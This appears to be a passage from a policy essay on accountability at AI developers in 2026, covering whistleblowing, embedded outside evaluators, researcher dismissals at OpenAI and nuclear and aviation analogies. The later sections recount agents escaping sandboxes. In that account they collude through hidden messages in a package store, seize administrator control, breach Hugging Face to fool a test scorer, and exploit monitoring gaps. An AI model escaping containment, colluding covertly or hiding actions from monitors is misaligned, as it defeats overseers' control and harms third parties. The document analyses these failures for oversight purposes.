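Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Reporting lines are badly suited to this concern because it is a prediction about incentives, not a report of a particular violation. OpenAI's Compliance team would probably classify it as a disagreement over company strategy, and SB 53's requirement of a specific and substantial danger would be hard to meet.

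He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of promoting the company's stock. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares, though attacking OpenAI in public was unlikely to raise their value. His short time at Anthropic also meant he had less to lose there than a colleague with years of accumulated shares.

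Coxon's resignation combined exit with voice, much as Hirschman expected of people who cannot escape the harm by leaving. It won him a huge audience, and Senator Bernie Sanders, already a critic of the industry, endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. It also removed a worried person from the training team. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, so at least some felt able to criticise the company under their own names. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as saying that senior people express fears in private that they tone down in the press. If he is right, investors and regulators are hearing a milder version of what executives believe.

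### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA pays for the system but does not see who wrote the reports. NASA removes names and identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.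 The system has received more than two million reports.

The arrangement lowers the risk of reporting and gives the reporter good reason to think that somebody will read the report and pass on the lesson. An AI company's internal hotline can't pass lessons on to the rest of the industry, because reports of a near miss stay inside the company. This summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments. Each might have benefited from hearing about the other's trouble earlier.

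AI developers would find it hard to copy aviation's incident-reporting system. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps only 20 people know about a strange result in an unreleased model, so removing names would not hide who reported it. Developers would also worry about revealing secrets to competitors. Immunity from a regulator would help AI researchers less than it helps pilots, because pilots fear losing their licences to the FAA, while researchers mostly fear their employers. The system would probably work best for technical surprises, such as an agent switching off its monitor. It would help much less when an employee's complaint is that the chief executive ignored such a surprise.

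### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids nuclear companies to punish workers for raising safety concerns and bans agreements that would stop workers from talking to the regulator. OpenAI's old exit papers would have been hard to defend under that ban. In a 1996 policy on employees' freedom to raise concerns, the NRC said it expects companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment". Workers can also go straight to the NRC, which stations inspectors at every plant.

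Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had all these protections. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water.

The signs had been visible for years. Rust kept clogging air filters inside the reactor building, so staff changed them far more often than normal, and in 2000 engineers photographed reddish deposits on the lid. People were used to boric acid and treated it as a cleaning problem. The NRC's inspectors also missed what the signs meant. In late 2001 the agency considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, but let it run until February. Its inspector general later found that the cost to the owner, FirstEnergy, had influenced the decision.

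The case of Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant, shows how hard it can be to sort people into whistleblowers and wrongdoers. He said that he asked for more time to clean the reactor lid in 2000 and that managers refused. FirstEnergy dismissed him in 2002, and he claimed retaliation. In 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to mislead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the lid's condition. He may have argued for caution inside the company and then gone along with a reassuring account for the regulator. An AI safety researcher who loses an internal argument and is then asked to help write the public test report could face a similar choice.

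Protection from retaliation could not help workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant who no longer saw the deposits as a danger, and it did little for those who expected managers to put production first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the plant closed until 2004 and checked whether staff felt free to raise concerns before allowing a restart. American AI regulators have no comparable power.

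## Professional peers and outside assessors

A safety researcher who loses an argument with her managers still has peers at other companies, universities and non-profit labs who understand the problem. They can criticise her employer's work in public or refuse to collaborate with it, but they can't overrule its decisions. Since October 2026, some of them have also had formal access to the developers as assessors, though the terms of that access vary considerably.

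### How peers exert influence

Many current AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reading this text, called the chain of thought, can sometimes reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 a group that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve this source of evidence. The paper was not binding, but it gave researchers at rival companies a common standard.

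That standard became part of a design debate in 2026, when staff at several companies discussed models that would reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI researcher who had co-led the 2025 paper, posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Wall Street Journal described this in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni later worked on a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

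On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said publicly he was worried about a race towards models nobody can monitor. No law or company rule obliged him to respond. He probably cared what other researchers would think, and the joint paper had described what they should look for.

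Researchers also take their standards with them when they change jobs. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for other companies, before he joined OpenAI. His colleague Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. A developer that wants to hire such people has a reason to protect its reputation among them. But an assessor who hopes to work for the company she is assessing may soften her criticism.

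Some reviewers give companies scores that can affect their reputations. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Jennifer Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, but the average was 54 per cent. Companies can apparently tolerate poor scores, at least if their customers and investors don't read them.

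Peers can also test a rival's models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. Such tests can expose faults that a company's own tests miss. But they come too late to affect the original release, and they reveal little about how the company decided to release the model.

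### Is AI safety research a profession?

The medical and legal professions control who may practise. A doctor who falsifies records can lose her licence, whatever her employer thinks of her. AI safety researchers have specialised knowledge and firm ideas about good work, but they need no licence, follow no binding code and answer to no disciplinary body. A company could therefore put someone in charge of its safety tests even if every other specialist distrusted that person.

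Engineering falls in between. Many American engineers in industry work without a licence because state laws exempt them. But under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics, an engineer whose superiors overrule them in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Boisjoly's view that he had no reason to go further once his managers had heard him is hard to reconcile with that rule. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, also has a code and can expel members who break it, but nobody has to be a member to train an AI model.

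AI safety researchers can have professional accountability in Romzek and Dubnick's sense without a licence, as long as their managers defer to them. If the managers stop deferring, the researchers have little else to appeal to, because no outside body has established what they owe the public or their peers.

Licensing might make things worse for now. Researchers still disagree about which tests are good, and many of those qualified to judge work for the developers, so a licensing board could entrench weak methods or exclude critics. A short written code would be easier to agree on. It could specify when a researcher must report an unexplained result and what she may tell colleagues outside the company.

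### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, staff at several major developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang was among the signatories. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni credit her with coining the term "pacing" and report that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

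A collective letter makes it easier for employees who are afraid to speak up. One name among hundreds attracts less attention, and a company would find it awkward to punish everyone who signed. Executives also have more reason to listen, since they can't attribute the concern to one unhappy employee. Many signatories probably worked outside safety research, so the letter was weaker as an expert judgment but better evidence of what the workforce wanted.

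Industry leaders soon echoed the letter's language. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman said he agreed. It's hard to tell how much the letter influenced them, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack came between the letter and the essay. Executives could also endorse the general idea without delaying any particular model. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for cooperation between countries, which no employer could deliver by itself, whereas the employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 wanted one decision from one board.

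The most concrete result of Amodei's essay was Anthropic's commitment to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to that of employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with an outsider.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI began investigating who had leaked information about its model designs. In September its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

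Greenblatt was an outside friend, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR's team. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's own Slack, a workplace messaging service.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that they believed OpenAI was punishing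 them for being outspoken, which the company disputes.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says he shared his proposal with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets. Wang says she was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

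Nobody has publicly established who leaked to The Information. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny it. The contents of the Signal messages are also unknown, and there may be no complete record because some were set to disappear. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, which is plausible, but they also make it harder for an employer to check what its staff have shared. OpenAI says its rules were clear, while the researchers say it was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. A dated copy of the rules would help outsiders judge these accounts.

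In October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its pledge on embedded evaluators, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and circulate the letter internally. None of the three bodies is known to have replied. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI would soon announce more work with outside organisations. Its research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

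#### What the researchers owed, and to whom

The dismissals were a conflict between hierarchical and professional accountability, although both sides had safety-related reasons. An employer is entitled to decide who receives its secrets. Model designs are valuable to hostile governments as well as competitors, and OpenAI's employees had complained for years that its security was too lax. From the company's point of view, researchers should not decide for themselves which private channels are safe enough.

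The researchers also answered to outside experts, who needed information to check OpenAI's work. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak, whom the company had made METR's technical contact, argued internally that METR would not get enough access. To do that job well, he had to satisfy both OpenAI and METR.

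OpenAI could resolve the conflict in its own favour because only it could dismiss anybody. The professional community could respond only with its own judgement. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which suggests that it did not share OpenAI's suspicion of him. A written professional code might not have saved the researchers' jobs, since most professions also require confidentiality. But it would have given them a standard that OpenAI had not written, and outsiders could have used it to judge their conduct.

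The effect on other staff may matter more than the merits of each case. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know exactly what they are allowed to say will tend to say much less than they could. Assessors who depend on conversations with those employees would then learn less.

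### From invited testers to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testing depended mostly on informal favours. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Anthropic later worked more closely with METR for a 2025 review, sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and supplying further evidence in writing and conversation (METR, 2025). Both the report and the review changed as a result.

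A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. One person from METR and one from Redwood later carried out a three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things a developer's own staff miss. But The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish.

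#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment (making models behave as intended). The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (internal design).

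METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without asking permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Assessors in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

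The exception for architecture covers the subject of the dispute at OpenAI. METR can presumably still measure whether a model's written reasoning remains useful, but it may not learn early that Anthropic is considering a design that would make the reasoning harder to read.

#### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

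| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Access | Length | Employee-like, as pledged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and METR** | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six people with tools close to those of internal risk staff | No end date announced | Largely, apart from model architecture and other excluded categories |
| **OpenAI and Apollo** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people with selected models, code and data, and approved staff to interview | Four months | No |
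| **OpenAI and METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No length announced | No |
| **OpenAI and Transluce** | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | No, by Transluce's own account |
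| **OpenAI and Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not clearly defined | No length announced | Unclear |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

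Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

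Another of Apollo's conditions, quoted by thezvi, is that it cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are unavailable, Apollo can only report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what an employee can usefully reveal.

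#### How the agreements compare with the pledges

The dismissed researchers say Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic made an equivalent promise, and its arrangement with METR comes close to meeting it. OpenAI's agreements are more limited in both time and access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, a rule that is unlikely to apply between colleagues.

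In October, METR argued that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than what METR had proposed for itself. thezvi also noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is probably what an outside forum most needs to know.

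OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company presenting the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which requires less than Altman promised. A cautious start makes sense for a company that has just been accused of poor security. But Altman mentioned no such limits when he made his promise in September, so OpenAI should explain whether it still intends to keep that promise and by when.

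GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had already recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating problems. The assessments would cover alignment, the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, and those agents' permissions. A six-week pilot can examine part of this, but it will miss anything that changes after it ends.

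### What an assessor can do with a bad finding

None of these arrangements is known to let an assessor stop a developer from going ahead. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR has no such power and relies mainly on its freedom to publish.

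Transluce has a weaker right to publish but a clearer route to someone with authority. It can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Because the committee can halt a release, this arrangement is a good example of what Bovens calls diagonal accountability.

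In the invented example, an assessor with METR's terms at Anthropic could hear about the seven strange runs from the safety team and publish a warning, subject to the permitted redactions. One with Transluce's terms could tell the committee but could not publish, because the model would still be internal. Ideally, an assessor would have the right to do both. The chief executive would then know that the directors could find out in time to stop the launch and that the public could find out later.

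Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might not achieve much if its findings had little influence on decisions. A developer could address this without giving outsiders a veto by requiring the chief executive to respond in writing to each serious finding before a release. The board could then judge whether the response gave a good reason to proceed.

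### How independent are the assessors?

Relying on a developer for access can make an assessor less independent, because the assessor usually wants to be invited back. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four assurance levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit involves |
|---|---|
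| **AAL-1** | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information. This roughly matches the best existing practice. |
| **AAL-2** | More access, less reliance on the company's own statements, and an examination of the company as well as its systems |
| **AAL-3** | Deeper and more continuous verification, which leaves less room for the company to mislead the auditors |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous verification strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the company, as an agreement between rival countries might require |

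Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Transluce's pilot looks like the first level, since it is short and covers selected systems. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has several features of the second. Neither could reliably detect a company determined to hide something.

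The same paper says that, to be independent, auditors should disclose their financial ties to developers, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work on standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also suggests looking for ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the company they examine. OpenAI's protocols include sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but its four assessors are each working under different terms.

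Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research normally asks for a fair market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company concerned, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). A paid assessor with few customers risks losing much of its income if it offends one of them. Relying on donations isn't necessarily better, because a donor may own part of an AI company.

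The assessors have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it has large gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the standard cannot deal with the fear of losing future access. His tone is polemical, and a gap in the rules does not show that anyone has slanted a report. But job offers are a real concern in such a small field. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

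Goodfire's project looks more like technical help than oversight, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent assessment just because Goodfire is a separate company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole programme, because OpenAI controls much of what the assessors examine and sometimes who does the assessing. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article objects to appear in the assessors' own announcements.

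One easy safeguard is for assessors to state whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't also have to trust each company's choice of what to remove.

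### Why nuclear operators listened to their peers

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, and the operators there recognised the problem in time, but the lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and review one another's plants.

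About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work and checks procedures, and INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly therefore has to face people who understand what the grade means. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered this peer pressure one of INPO's main sources of influence.

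The companies had strong reasons to care about each other's mistakes. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor review can be expensive as well as embarrassing.

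INPO also benefited from having a regulator behind it, which made its private criticism harder to ignore. It complained for years about Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, but too little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left within months.

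AI developers face only some of these pressures. The attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny to the whole industry, so developers have some interest in each other's conduct. But they don't share liability for accidents, no mutual insurer charges them more for poor safety, and no American regulator can close them down as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes practices for outside assessment but lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how much they can examine.

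Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to peer inspection. In INPO's early years, most power companies had local monopolies, so the engineers who inspected a plant rarely worked for a competitor. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers read about its unreleased models. Independent assessors could inspect each company instead and give it a confidential grade, announced at a meeting of all the chief executives. The grades would not need to reveal any designs. Companies would have a stronger reason to improve if insurers or large customers also demanded to see the grades.

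Peer review can still miss a danger that the whole field has got used to. INPO was reviewing Davis-Besse during the years its reactor lid was corroding. AI assessors come from a much smaller field, and many have worked with or for the companies they now examine.

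## How OpenAI and Anthropic handled warnings about their agents in 2026

In the spring and early summer of 2026, several people at OpenAI saw signs that AI agents were getting around the limits the company had set for them. OpenAI did not shut down the tests involved until 19 July. By then, agents had broken into Hugging Face, which knew it had been attacked but not by whom. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account of events from May, when staff first saw the signs, to October, when training restarted, but almost everything known about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from the company itself.

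### From the first sighting to the attack

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them away from other systems and, in many cases, from the internet and one another. The agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in this store on 12 May, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and several cases of forbidden internet access, but this information did not reach the people who needed it in July.

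On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that OpenAI uses to measure how dangerous a model could be. They found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

That advice is easier to understand without hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and OpenAI's researchers were used to models finding unintended shortcuts, most of which the company had patched. Once the responders had traced the scanning to a known test, it probably seemed less alarming. NASA's "in-family" label similarly made foam strikes seem less alarming.

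The agents' heavy use of the package store crashed it on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know that the agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered, although the on-call responders had identified it eight days before the incident. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

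The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that 700 of them took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July after another internal alert. On 20 July, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies soon realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly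 admitted its involvement on 21 July.

The table marks where the warning got stuck. OpenAI does not name the staff involved, so the third column is partly inferred.

| Date | Who knew what | Whom they answered to | What they did | Time to the next step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12 May to late May** | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the agents' messages | – | Nothing | About two weeks | Failure to notice |
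| **Late May** | A team had seen the messages and forbidden internet access | Their own managers | Did not get the information to those who led the July response | About a month | Failure to escalate |
| **27 June** | Security responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network | Security managers | Advised that the test could continue | 8 days | Failure to act |
| **5 to 7 July** | Incident leaders knew that agents had taken over the package store, but not about the message board | Senior executives | Rebuilt the store and restarted the tests | About a day | Failure to escalate what other staff already knew |
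| **8 to 18 July** | OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, which disclosed a break-in on 16 July | – | Asked Hugging Face on 17 July about OpenAI's own data | 11 days | Failure to notice |
| **19 July** | Security staff saw suspicious use of internal credentials | Senior executives | Began stopping the tests | 1 day | None |
| **20 to 21 July** | OpenAI and Hugging Face had connected their investigations | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public | Told Hugging Face, then admitted involvement publicly | – | None |

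About eight weeks passed between the team's sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The failures in May and June were mostly failures to pass information on and act on it. After the restart in July, OpenAI was not watching closely enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company already had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. According to The New York Times, two employees had complained to executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests, and OpenAI's account shows that they had identified a real weakness.

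OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring methods. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test, and nobody did on 27 June.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and assigned Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers it later dismissed, to work with them. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they used AI tools to help read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

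The terms of the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The investigators therefore studied the agents' conduct in great detail but had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which was the key question for judging OpenAI's accountability.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that, while editing the report, its staff worried they might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions.

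A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident on 21 September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the brief's finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's account, but it makes a lack of understanding sound like the whole problem. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel OpenAI had not intended. They may not have grasped how dangerous this was, but they knew enough to consider stopping the test.

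OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the incident on 26 August, and accepted slightly more blame in the blog post. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says "should have". The blog post also says that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face had published its own report four weeks earlier, with more technical evidence.

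### Pauses and restarts at OpenAI

After connecting its agents to the break-in, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July, they found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too. A company can't reliably stop a model without a complete record of where it is running.

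OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, so the pause can't be credited to the attack alone. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

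OpenAI also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring software. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet. If the alert on 27 June had been classed as severe, the responders would have been expected to pause the test under such a rule, because the alert was plainly not a false alarm. But the rule depends on that classification, and "expected to pause" leaves some room for an exception.

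#### The September pause

The next warning came around 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October.

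This check was much more thorough than the one in July, when OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package store. But OpenAI still based the decision to restart on its own assessment, and the public did not learn of it until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, a day earlier, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring records. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

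#### Safety cases and the shelved model

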